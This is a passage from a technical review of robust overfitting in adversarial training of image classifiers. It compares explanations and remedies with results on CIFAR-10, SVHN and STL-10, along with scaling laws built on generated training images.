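Loss scaling seems to eliminate robust overfitting when robustness is measured with PGD, but under AutoAttack the same network is much less robust than one trained with ordinary adversarial training, even after the latter has overfitted. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known sensitivity to attacks that rescale the logits. A small gap in robustness between the best and final checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that a method works, since the network can be equally fragile at both. Weight perturbation remains effective under AutoAttack, but it could work for a different reason, because it also favours flat minima.

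### Sharp minima

Another explanation, associated with Stutz and colleagues, is that training ends in a sharp minimum, where a slight change to the weights raises the loss steeply. A toy example shows how this could hurt robustness on new images. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, the loss on attacked training images is $a w^2$, and the loss on attacked test images is $a(w - 0.3)^2$. Training moves the weight to zero, where the training loss is zero and the test loss is $0.09a$. The test loss is then 0.09 if the minimum is flat, with $a = 1$, but 1.8 if it is sharp, with $a = 20$.

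Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies found the loss surface becomes much sharper during robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues provide some further support. They tested whether four measures of a network's complexity could predict the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, and they included networks trained on random labels. Three measures failed, and sometimes gave the random-label networks lower complexity scores than the normal ones. The fourth, the flatness of the loss surface with respect to the weights, was the most reliable.

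Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is the corresponding remedy. At each step, it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. The loss stays low under this perturbation only where the loss surface is fairly flat. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, AutoAttack accuracy with AWP fell only from 50.1% to 49.9%.

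But flattening the minimum does not always prevent the decline in robustness. Averaging a network's weights over many training steps also finds flatter minima. It raised AutoAttack accuracy at the best snapshot from 47.5% to 49.9%, but accuracy still fell to 43.8% by the end of training because the average included more and more overfitted weights. Sharpness could also be a symptom rather than a cause. To fit every attacked image, a network may need a complicated decision boundary that even a small change to the weights would disturb. In that case, sharpness would rise as robustness fell, and we would still need to explain why the network fits those images at all.

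### The attacker falls behind

Wang and colleagues treat adversarial training as a contest between the attacker and the training procedure. While the learning rate is high, the two sides reach a balance in which the network resists some attacks but keeps failing against others. A lower learning rate allows finer adjustments to the decision boundary, so the network can memorise the attacks that used to succeed.

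Their account of why this does harm uses a distinction between robust and non-robust features. For two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is any function $g$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,g(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \ge 0$$

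A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it unreliable. An example could be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of dogs than of cats.

Suppose an attacker adds this texture to a training picture of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning-rate drop, the network memorises that the altered picture is a cat, partly by learning to treat the dog texture as a sign of a cat. An attacker can then push the network towards "cat" on a new picture of a dog by strengthening the dog texture already in it. Before the drop, the attacker would have had to add features of another class.

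Wang and colleagues tested several steps of this account on CIFAR-10. They collected attacked training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and ran later snapshots of the network on them. Snapshots from epoch 150 onward classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had not been dropped, and most of them correctly if it had. So after the drop, the network does memorise attacks it could not fit before.

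A more specific prediction is that if the classifier often mistook cats for dogs in training before the drop, attacks on new images should make it mistake more dogs for cats after the drop. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of mistake increased steadily after the drop and stayed near zero in runs without one. Noisy labels or sharp minima would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence for this explanation.

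The timing of robust overfitting also fits this explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it began whenever they lowered the learning rate, and larger drops, up to a factor of 20, made it worse. When they never lowered the rate, it did not occur during the run. The SVHN result shows that robust overfitting does not require a drop, but the result is consistent with the broader idea that a low learning rate gives the network an advantage over the attack.

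They also varied the perturbation budget from 0 to 20/255. Robust overfitting worsened as the budget rose to about 10/255, then became milder at larger budgets. Their explanation is that a weak attacker adds too few non-robust features to do much harm, while a very strong one prevents the network from memorising these features even at a low learning rate.

This suggests making the attacker stronger when the learning rate drops. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 8/255 to 10/255 or 12/255 at that point reduced robust overfitting, but raising it to 16/255 harmed robustness. The main remedy, ReBAT, instead limits the network by using a smaller learning-rate drop and penalising differences between the current network's predictions and those of a version with averaged weights. With ReBAT, AutoAttack accuracy was 51.1% at the best snapshot and 51.2% at the end of training.

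### Can experiments separate the causes?

Wang and colleagues list the competing remedies side by side for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Suspected cause | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | none | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Weight averaging | sharp minima | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| AWP | sharp minima | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| Temporal ensembling | one-hot labels | 50.1% | 49.1% |
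| Weight perturbation on small-loss images | small-loss images | 50.7% | 50.3% |
| ReBAT | imbalance | 51.1% | 51.2% |

Each suspected cause has at least one remedy that nearly eliminates the loss of robustness, and the remedies overlap. For example, ReBAT's penalty resembles temporal ensembling and also flattens the loss surface. All of the remedies make it harder for the network to fit the last and most difficult attacked images, which may be why they work.

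The four explanations are largely compatible and can be read as describing different parts of one process. A low learning rate lets the network fit attacked images that it previously got wrong. It becomes confident about ambiguous images to match their one-hot labels. The loss on these images becomes small, and the minimum becomes sharper.

The two explanations differ on which images matter and what happens when the attack gets stronger. Because the same images are hard for different networks, one could test the explanations by using a separate network to find the hardest tenth and removing those images before the learning rate drops. If unsuitable labels are the cause, this should reduce robust overfitting more than removing a random tenth would, but it should make little difference if small-loss images are the cause.

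Another test would keep the usual learning-rate drop but replace the one-hot label for each attacked image with a soft label from an early-stopped network, without averaging any weights. If robust overfitting disappeared, the one-hot labels would be the most likely cause. If it persisted, the low learning rate would be enough to cause it even with better targets.

Wang and colleagues found less robust overfitting when they used a larger budget after the drop. The label explanation on its own predicts more, because a larger budget makes attacked images more ambiguous and one-hot labels less suitable. The result favours the imbalance explanation, but it also fits the small-loss explanation, because a stronger attack raises the loss on images that had become easy.

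It would help to measure when the minimum becomes sharp. If that happened only after robust test error had begun to rise, sharpness could not have started the rise. One could also check whether adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) removes the correlation between pairs of classes. If AWP stopped robust overfitting but left the correlation intact, what the model wrongly learns about non-robust features would probably not be the main cause.

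### Enough capacity, too little generalisation

All of these explanations assume that the network is large enough to fit the attacked training images. One could suspect the reverse, that robust networks do badly on new images because they are too small for such a demanding task. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested this with 1-Lipschitz networks. In such a network, every layer ensures that its output never moves farther than its input, measured in L2 distance. If an attacker changes the picture by a length of $\epsilon$, the list of scores also moves by at most $\epsilon$, and the difference between any two scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$. The network's answer is therefore certain to survive the attack if

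$$m(x) > \sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$$

where $m(x)$ is the logit margin. For a budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, a margin just above 0.2 is enough. The share of images that pass this test is the certified robust accuracy. It is a proven lower bound, so neither a weak attack nor gradient masking can inflate it.

Prach and Lampert trained a convolutional network and a fully connected one on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without randomly cropping, flipping or otherwise varying the training images. They chose a loss that rewards margins large enough for an L2 budget of 1, about twice the budget that Rice and colleagues used. Both networks fitted the training images robustly, and the fully connected one reached almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at a budget of 1. Both did much worse on test images at every budget.

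These networks were large enough to fit the training set with a wide safety margin, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the poor test results, at least with 50,000 training images. Prach and Lampert point out that this doesn't prove the networks could represent a robust classifier for all possible photographs, and they expect larger networks to help once there is much more data. The experiment shows a large gap between training and test images after very long training, but it doesn't show whether test robustness had once been higher, because it doesn't compare the best snapshot with the final one.

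Dong and colleagues found that ordinary networks have even more capacity. They replaced all CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and trained a Wide ResNet with TRADES at 8/255. It reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Plain adversarial training failed on the same task because gradients were unstable early in training, not because the network was too small. It succeeded when training began with the loss on unmodified images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones.

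Another experiment by Prach and Lampert suggests why robust fitting generalises so poorly. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 of the 3,072 components hold about 72% of the variance. With only these, a 1-Lipschitz network could robustly fit 97% of the training images, but even a standard network classified only 43% of test images correctly. The components after the first 512 together hold about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network using only these classified 85% of test images correctly.

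The large patterns thus make it easy to memorise the training set robustly but are of little use for classifying new images. The small patterns are very useful for that, but an attacker can easily overwrite them. When Prach and Lampert kept components 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 and removed those in between, a standard network reached 86% test accuracy, but robust test accuracy was 35%.

They also construct an extreme case where this can be proved. For a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 22 large entries of +1 or −1 and one tiny entry whose sign gives the label. An arbitrary table also assigns the correct label to every combination of the large entries, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. But the training set covers at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations. A standard classifier uses the tiny entry and is always right, while a robust one can't rely on that entry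 and has to guess for nearly every new input. Averaged over all such tables, its accuracy is below 51%, whatever the learning method. Photographs are far less arbitrary than this table, but the example shows that a training set can be large enough for accuracy and still far too small for robustness.

### Kernel theory

Hou and colleagues report that Fu and Wang (2025) showed theoretically that prolonged adversarial training eventually degrades robustness in neural tangent kernel (NTK) networks. They also cite a 2019 result by Gao and colleagues that adversarial training can reach the best robust weights near the starting point if it runs for a suitable time. The two results are consistent if training passes close to a robust solution and then moves away from it.

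The internal features of an NTK network stay almost fixed, so robust overfitting could arise from how a network combines the features it already has, without its learning new ones. This is compatible with the imbalance explanation, in which the network associates an existing feature with the wrong class. But real image networks change their features during training, and the result as Hou and colleagues summarise it does not explain why robust error rises so soon after a learning-rate drop.

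### Catastrophic overfitting

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure of adversarial training that uses a single-step attack such as FGSM. Single-step training is popular because it takes much less computation than training with PGD, a multi-step attack. The network may seem to be doing well, then lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, often within one epoch, while still resisting the single-step attack.

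This is possible because FGSM tests only one point. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly when the attacker shifts it by 0, 2/255 or 8/255 in the FGSM direction, but incorrectly at 4/255 and 6/255. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM jumps to 8/255 and fails. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the mistake on the way. Training uses only the failed FGSM attack, so it provides no signal for correcting the mistake.

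In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) describes how catastrophic overfitting can reinforce itself. Some single-step attacks produce abnormal adversarial examples, which do not mislead the network they target. Training on these examples further distorts the decision boundary, which leads to more of them. In one run with a perturbation budget of 16/255, robustness to PGD collapsed at epoch 9. Lin reports that suppressing the abnormal examples prevents the collapse. Lin also attributes catastrophic overfitting to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", rules inside the network that defeat the single-step attack without providing real robustness.

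Running a stronger attack on the training images is a simple way to tell the two failures apart. Rice and colleagues point out that this test reveals catastrophic overfitting, because the network is vulnerable even on those images. It does not reveal robust overfitting, because the network does resist the attack on its training images.

A network can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still show robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, a step size of 10/255 eventually caused catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 prevented it, but robust test error under PGD still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end of training.

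Lin argues that in catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting and overfitting in standard training, the model tends to memorise particular training patterns too strongly. This may well be true, and it agrees with much of the evidence on robust overfitting. But the two adversarial failures still differ in practice, because a stronger training attack can prevent catastrophic overfitting, while robust overfitting occurs even when the training attack is PGD.

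## When does longer adversarial training help?

Longer adversarial training helps when the network has enough different images to train on. In the runs that showed robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, networks saw the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, so more training steps also meant more repetition. Experiments with extra images separate the two. With millions of extra images, a network can train for 2,400 epochs and keep nearly all the robustness it gains.

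### Steps and repetitions

Training for 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes 10 million image presentations. Each image appears 200 times, although random cropping and a new attack make each appearance slightly different. With 20 million distinct images, the same number of presentations would be half a pass, and no image would have to appear twice. The number of weight updates would be the same in both cases.

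Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied the length of training with and without extra images. They added 500,000 photographs from 80 million tiny images, the collection behind CIFAR-10, with labels from a separate classifier. An epoch meant 50,000 presentations in both settings. The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under a strong combination of attacks:

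| Epochs | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25% | not tested |
| 100 | 49.89% | 53.20% |
| 200 | 50.80% | 57.37% |
| 400 | 50.16% | 58.41% |
| 800 | not tested | 56.98% |

Training with the extra images for 800 epochs did 1.43 points worse than training with them for 400. The standard deviation over ten repeats of the 400-epoch run was only 0.25 points, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Gowal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not benefit from longer training.

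However, half of every batch still came from CIFAR-10. In the 800-epoch run, each CIFAR-10 image appeared 400 times, as often as in the 400-epoch run without extra data, and each extra image appeared 40 times. The experiment therefore increased both training length and repetition. Another test kept the length at 400 epochs and changed the mix. Robust accuracy was 51.8% when CIFAR-10 made up nine tenths of each batch, 58.4% when it made up half and about 59.4% when it made up three tenths. The total number of image presentations was the same in each run, so the gain came from repeating the original images less and using more of the extra images.

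*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) used the same 500,000 extra photographs and found that robust overfitting disappeared. This is compatible with the drop at 800 epochs because the two experiments measured different things. Rebuffi and colleagues followed the snapshots within one run and saw no decline after the learning rate fell, while Gowal and colleagues compared the best snapshots of separate runs. If a short run peaks at 58% and a long run peaks at 57%, and both stay at their peaks, neither shows robust overfitting, but the longer run is worse.

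The training also differed. Rebuffi and colleagues' standard run lasted 400 epochs, the length that worked best for Gowal and colleagues, and lowered the learning rate once instead of twice. They used TRADES, while the runs in the table used plain adversarial training. Their result doesn't rule out a lower peak at 800 epochs.

### Training on generated images

The clearest evidence comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023). A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into pictures like those in its training set. The paper's model was trained only on CIFAR-10 and could generate any number of labelled pictures of each class.

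They trained a Wide ResNet for 400 epochs, or 20 million presentations, with different numbers of generated images. Original images filled 30% of each batch whenever they added up to a million generated ones, so each original appeared 120 times and only the repetition of the generated images varied:

| Distinct generated images | Appearances of each | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
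|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | about 0.3 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Final robust accuracy rises by 14.7 points when the number of generated images increases from 50,000 to a million and the number of training steps stays the same. This is strong evidence that the harm comes from training repeatedly on too little data. A good deal of repetition can still be harmless, since robust overfitting had disappeared when each generated image appeared 28 times.

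Beyond 500,000 images the gains were small, partly because the runs were too short to use the data. A 400-epoch run has room for at most 20 million presentations, so most of the 50 million images never appeared. Wang, Pang and colleagues then kept 20 million generated images and trained for longer, with originals filling a fifth of each batch:

| Epochs | Appearances of each original | Appearances of each generated image | AutoAttack accuracy, final |
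|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 0.8 | 63.84% |
| 800 | 160 | 1.6 | 65.63% |
| 1,200 | 240 | 2.4 | 66.60% |
| 1,600 | 320 | 3.2 | 67.10% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 4.0 | 67.17% |
| 2,400 | 480 | 4.8 | 67.30% |

Without generated images, the same network ended at 44.9% after 400 epochs and 44.6% after 800. With generated images, training for six times as many steps as in the 400-epoch run did no harm. The last 400 epochs added only 0.13 points, about as much as repeated runs vary, so longer training had nearly stopped helping.

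The column for the original images complicates the explanation. Each original appeared 480 times in the longest run, more often than in the 400-epoch run without generated images, yet robustness did not collapse. So repeating some images is harmless if enough other images accompany them. Training accuracy fell as the number of generated images grew, which suggests that the network could no longer fit the whole attacked training set. The 800-epoch results of Gowal and colleagues are compatible with this, because their training used fewer extra images and gave the originals a larger share of each batch. The classifier that labelled their extra photographs may also have made mistakes that the network would memorise in a long run.

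The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; a lower FID means a closer match. With a million generated images, AutoAttack accuracy was 57.8% at an FID of 35.5, 62.8% at 2.5 and 63.4% at 1.8.

A generator can help even if it was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier. Wang, Pang and colleagues treat it as a learned form of data augmentation. It supplies plausible variations of those images, and the classifier has to resist attacks on the variations too. Real photographs from outside the dataset can be less useful if they fit the task poorly. When Gowal and colleagues increased their selection of extra photographs from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.1%. At a million, where the added photographs matched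 the CIFAR-10 classes less well, it was 58.9%. They call this last change detrimental, but a drop of 0.2 points is within the noise.

### Remedies that need no extra images

Early stopping keeps the snapshot with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. This avoids the decline after the peak but cannot raise the peak itself. In Wang, Pang and colleagues' 400-epoch run without generated images, it selected epoch 86, which had an AutoAttack accuracy of 54.6%, compared with 44.9% at the end of training. With 20 million generated images, early stopping made almost no difference because the best snapshot came near the end.

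Gowal and colleagues chose snapshots by their accuracy under 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images. With that many images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, although comparing snapshots on the same images cancels part of the error. The attack used to choose snapshots must also be strong enough. One of their networks, trained with a variant of adversarial training called MART, had 71.1% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under their stronger attacks.

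Weight averaging keeps a second set of weights, $\theta'$, which follows the trained weights $\theta$ slowly:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The network uses $\theta'$ when tested. With $\tau = 0.999$, the influence of any one set of weights halves after about 693 steps, or seven epochs at the batch size of 512 that Rebuffi and colleagues used. In Gowal and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 alone, averaging raised the best robust accuracy from 50.8% to as much as 52.3%. In the comparison of remedies described earlier, it helped the final snapshot less than the best one, because robust overfitting continued.

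Data augmentation changes the training images at random. The usual method on CIFAR-10 pads the picture by four pixels on each side, crops it back to its original size and sometimes flips it. CutMix replaces part of one picture with part of another, Cutout blanks out a patch, and MixUp blends two pictures. Earlier studies had found these stronger methods unhelpful for adversarial training, but Rebuffi and colleagues found that they work well in combination with weight averaging. Their early-stopped networks had the following robust accuracies:

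| Augmentation | Without weight averaging | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Padding and cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

CutMix alone did not improve the best snapshot, but it kept robust accuracy steady after the learning-rate drop, so weight averaging combined many snapshots that were about equally good. These snapshots also made different mistakes. When three from one run were compared on 10,000 attacked test images, each misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging their weights therefore works somewhat like averaging the predictions of several networks. With CutMix and weight averaging together, robust accuracy was still rising at the end of training, so early stopping would have helped little. MixUp also prevented the decline but gave a smaller gain at the peak, and Cutout did not prevent it.

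CutMix seems to provide some of the same benefit as extra data. When Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with a million generated images, CutMix gave no further gain. Robust accuracy was 62.8% with CutMix and 63.4% with ordinary cropping and flipping.

With ten classes and a label smoothing value of 0.1, the correct class gets a target of 91% and each of the others gets 1%. Gowal and colleagues found that smoothing had no consistent effect on their early-stopped networks. Robust accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 51.3% across smoothing values, compared with 50.8% without smoothing. Wang, Pang and colleagues gained half a point from smoothing when they trained with a million generated images. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, smoothing only slightly reduced the later decline. Even together, smoothing and averaging are not enough to prevent that decline over a long run on 50,000 images, since Wang,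 Pang and colleagues used both in the run that lost 9.7 points.

The two remedies that target images with a large or small loss, temporal ensembling and weight perturbation, do better. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, tested them separately and together on a ResNet-18, with five runs each:

| Method on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack accuracy, best | AutoAttack accuracy, final | Accuracy on unmodified images, final |
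|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 48.0% | 42.6% | 84.4% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.0% | 49.0% | 82.7% |
| Weight perturbation | 50.4% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Both | 50.7% | 50.5% | 80.7% |

Combining weight perturbation with the other remedy raised robust accuracy by at most half a point over weight perturbation alone, and lowered ordinary accuracy by a point. This fits the view that both remedies prevent much the same overfitting.

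When a method takes effect during training also matters. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, temporal ensembling did nothing to stop the decline, and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.8% to 39.7%. Hameed and Buesser explain that the network fits SVHN very early, but the method starts only near the first learning-rate drop. Weight perturbation limited the drop on SVHN to 2.4 points, from 51.6% to 49.2%.

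### Why the choice of snapshot can flatter a result

Hameed and Buesser chose the best snapshot by its accuracy on the test images, as several studies of robust overfitting do. This makes the best snapshot's reported accuracy slightly too high, because the highest of several measurements is partly due to chance.

Suppose that 200 snapshots all have a true robust accuracy of 50%. On 10,000 test images, chance moves each measurement by about half a point. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 200 measurements would average about 51.4%, but that snapshot would score about 50% on new images. With only ten snapshots, the highest would average about 50.8%. A method evaluated at more epochs can therefore look better just because its best score is picked from more measurements.

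Real snapshots from one run share most of their mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. Rice and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 points between selecting snapshots on test images and selecting them on held-out images. That is negligible next to a decline of five or ten points, but it matters when two remedies differ by a few tenths of a point.

Choosing the best snapshot by its accuracy on the test images inflates that accuracy. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the snapshot on validation images and then testing it once. The final snapshot doesn't need this precaution if they fixed the length of training in advance. For ordinary adversarial training, the inflated peak also makes the later decline look slightly larger than it is.

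### Scaling up

If almost every image is new, training for longer means training on more data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used this to measure how robustness grows with scale. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images and, with rare exceptions, showed each image once. Training on ordinary CIFAR-10 would take 100 to 2,000 epochs to show a network that many images, counting repeats.

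They fitted the loss on test images, which combined ordinary and attacked performance, with a formula of this form:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID of the generated images. If $\beta$ were 0.5, four times as many images would halve the middle term and leave the other two unchanged. In this formula, more training always lowers the loss, but by less and less, and poor generated images raise $E$.

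The fitted laws suggest increasing $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate when the images are good. They also imply that earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they used. Using the same amount of computation as Wang, Pang and colleagues' best run, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and gave it more images. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. An even smaller network would take less computation to run, and the formula predicts that one half the optimal size can reach the same loss with about 10% more training computation.

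Published results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 have followed the growth in data and training. The table includes a 2021 follow-up by Gowal and others that used an older diffusion model:

| Work | Added images | Epochs or equivalent | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | 200 | 57.20% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | none, with CutMix | 400 | 60.07% |
| Gowal and others, 2021 | 100 million generated | 2,000 | 66.11% |
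| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 2,000 | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | about 10,000 | 73.71% |

The last network trained on 500 million samples, with one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. If the total includes both kinds, each CIFAR-10 image appeared about 1,250 times and each generated image about 1.5 times. Another network, trained entirely on generated images, reached 71.7%, so high robustness does not require repeating the originals.

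The rows differ in more than training length, since the last one also uses a network of a different size. Generator quality can be compared more closely. With the same architecture, batch size, number of epochs (400) and number of generated images (one million), the newer diffusion model gave 65.54%, compared with 63.74% in earlier work.

The figure of 73.71% dates from 2024, and newer networks may have passed it. *VanillaBench*, a comparison published in July 2026, gives a range of 27% to 64% for robust CIFAR-10 networks at the same budget, but this excludes the three highest results in its table, so 64% is not the 2026 record. *VanillaBench* is more useful for its comparison of ordinary accuracy, in which the robust networks scored 4.8 to 7.8 points below standard networks of directly matching architecture. In April 2026, Mirsadeghi reported an AutoAttack accuracy of 26.36% for a new method,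 but this is an average over several datasets, and Mirsadeghi says the aim was not to set a record.

### The ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimate as 3,000 years on 25,000 modern processors. The runs they fitted used around $10^{22}$ operations in total, so the exact figures are distant extrapolations and deserve little confidence. However, the gains already slow within the measured range.

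Part of the ceiling may come from the test. An attack of 8/255 usually leaves the object recognisable, but an attack on a very robust network has to change features that people also rely on. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members and GPT-4 look at the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network, and judged 727 of them invalid because the original class was no longer clear. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

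Average human accuracy was 90.5%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would classify all the other attacked images correctly. The agreement is suggestive, but three colleagues are a small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still misclassifies 1,902 attacked images whose original class remains recognisable.

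## What can a comparison of CIFAR-10 with STL-10 establish?

Most of the evidence on long training comes from CIFAR-10, so results on a second dataset are a useful check. Pedraza and colleagues used CIFAR-10 for a first test of their idea and STL-10 as their main dataset. Comparing the two can show whether overfitting has the same kind of effect on both. It can't easily show on which dataset networks are more robust, because the datasets differ in several ways, and the difference in image size alone is enough to reverse the ranking.

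### Direction, size and level

A claim about direction is that a change in training raises robustness on both datasets, or lowers it on both. To test it, one compares a network trained with the change to one trained without it on each dataset, and checks whether the two differences have the same sign. Image size is the same within each pair, so it cannot affect the sign. The test requires adversarial examples generated separately for each network, a perturbation budget at which accuracy has not reached its floor on either dataset, and enough repeated runs to be sure of each sign.

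Claiming that the effect is equally large on both datasets requires a common scale, such as the percentage change in the median distance. If the distance grows from 0.4 to 0.5 on one dataset and from 1.2 to 1.5 on the other, it has grown by 25% on both, whatever the units. Changes in robust accuracy are harder to compare because they depend on how many images have distances close to the perturbation budget.

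A claim about the level of robustness is a claim that networks trained on one dataset are more robust than networks trained on the other. To support it, one has to decide which changes count as equally large in images of different sizes, and then rule out every other difference between the datasets as the cause.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, provide recent figures for all three claims. They trained the same Wide ResNet design on both datasets against attacks of 8/255, with STL-10 pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They also tried two ways of limiting the influence of hard training images. Pruning removes the hardest tenth of them. Difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS) keeps them all, but softens an image's label more if the network often got that image wrong during the first 90 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy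 under adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adapts its random starting points:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 51.80% | 33.12% |
| Adversarial training with pruning | 52.56% | 33.15% |
| Adversarial training with DPLS | 54.03% | 34.75% |
| TRADES | 54.08% | 33.16% |
| TRADES with pruning | 54.64% | 34.91% |
| TRADES with DPLS | 55.19% | 36.06% |

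DPLS raised robust accuracy on both datasets with both training methods, so the direction of its effect is clear, but the size is not. With plain adversarial training, DPLS gained 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on STL-10, but with TRADES it gained 1.1 and 2.9. Lee and colleagues also regard the pruning results as evidence that hard images do harm across datasets and algorithms, but one of the STL-10 gains from pruning is 0.03 points, or two or three of the 8,000 test images.

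The CIFAR-10 networks score about 19 to 21 points higher than the STL-10 networks in every row. Several factors unrelated to how a network handles an attack could explain that gap.

These networks are adversarially trained, so their results do not establish anything about overfitting under standard training. They are still a useful reference point because STL-10 does not seem to have a maintained leaderboard. RobustBench focuses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

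Even agreement on direction is modest evidence. If the direction were a matter of chance, two datasets would agree half the time. A flaw in the method can also produce the same false trend on both datasets. If the plateau in Pedraza and colleagues' CW success rates comes from the decision boundary turning away from old adversarial images, we should expect it on both datasets, so the second dataset does not help rule out this explanation.

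### Nine times as many pixels

An STL-10 picture has 27,648 colour values and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. If an attacker changes all $n$ values by the same amount $\epsilon$, the L2 length of the change is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

An STL-10 image has nine times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same L-infinity budget allows a change three times as long. At a budget of 8/255, the longest possible change is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 5.22 on STL-10. The FGSM distances that Pedraza and colleagues report for the normal regime average 8.93 on CIFAR-10 and 26.41 on STL-10. Their ratio of 2.96 is close to the threefold difference expected from image size alone, so we can learn almost nothing about the networks from these distances.

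The CW distances are more interesting, because no budget fixes them. Here are the averages for the normal regime in three different units:

| Measure of the CW change | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | STL-10 relative to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 length | 0.43 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| L2 length divided by the square root of the pixel count | 0.0134 | 0.0101 | 0.75 |
| Largest change to any value | 0.07 | 0.06 | about 0.9 |

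The STL-10 networks look more than twice as robust as the CIFAR-10 networks when measured by L2 length, but about three quarters as robust when that length is divided by the square root of the pixel count (32 for CIFAR-10 and 96 for STL-10). The two are nearly equal in the last row, but that row is the least reliable because CW was minimising the L2 length, and a different attack could probably have found changes with a smaller maximum.

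### Why neither correction is simply right

The earlier example of a network with a margin of 4 and a gradient of 3,072 entries of +0.1 or −0.1 can show what happens when a picture grows. There are at least three ways to turn a 32 by 32 picture into a 96 by 96 one:

- Copy each pixel into a block of three by three, and let the network average each block before doing anything else.
- Surround the picture with a grey border that the network ignores.
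- Photograph the scene again at a higher resolution, so that the picture contains new detail. Suppose that the network relies on all the values equally and that its gradient has the same L2 norm as before.

The margin stays at 4 in all three cases. The distances to the decision boundary are:

| Picture | L2 distance | L2 distance divided by $\sqrt{n}$ | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32 by 32 | 0.72 | 0.0130 | 3.3/255 |
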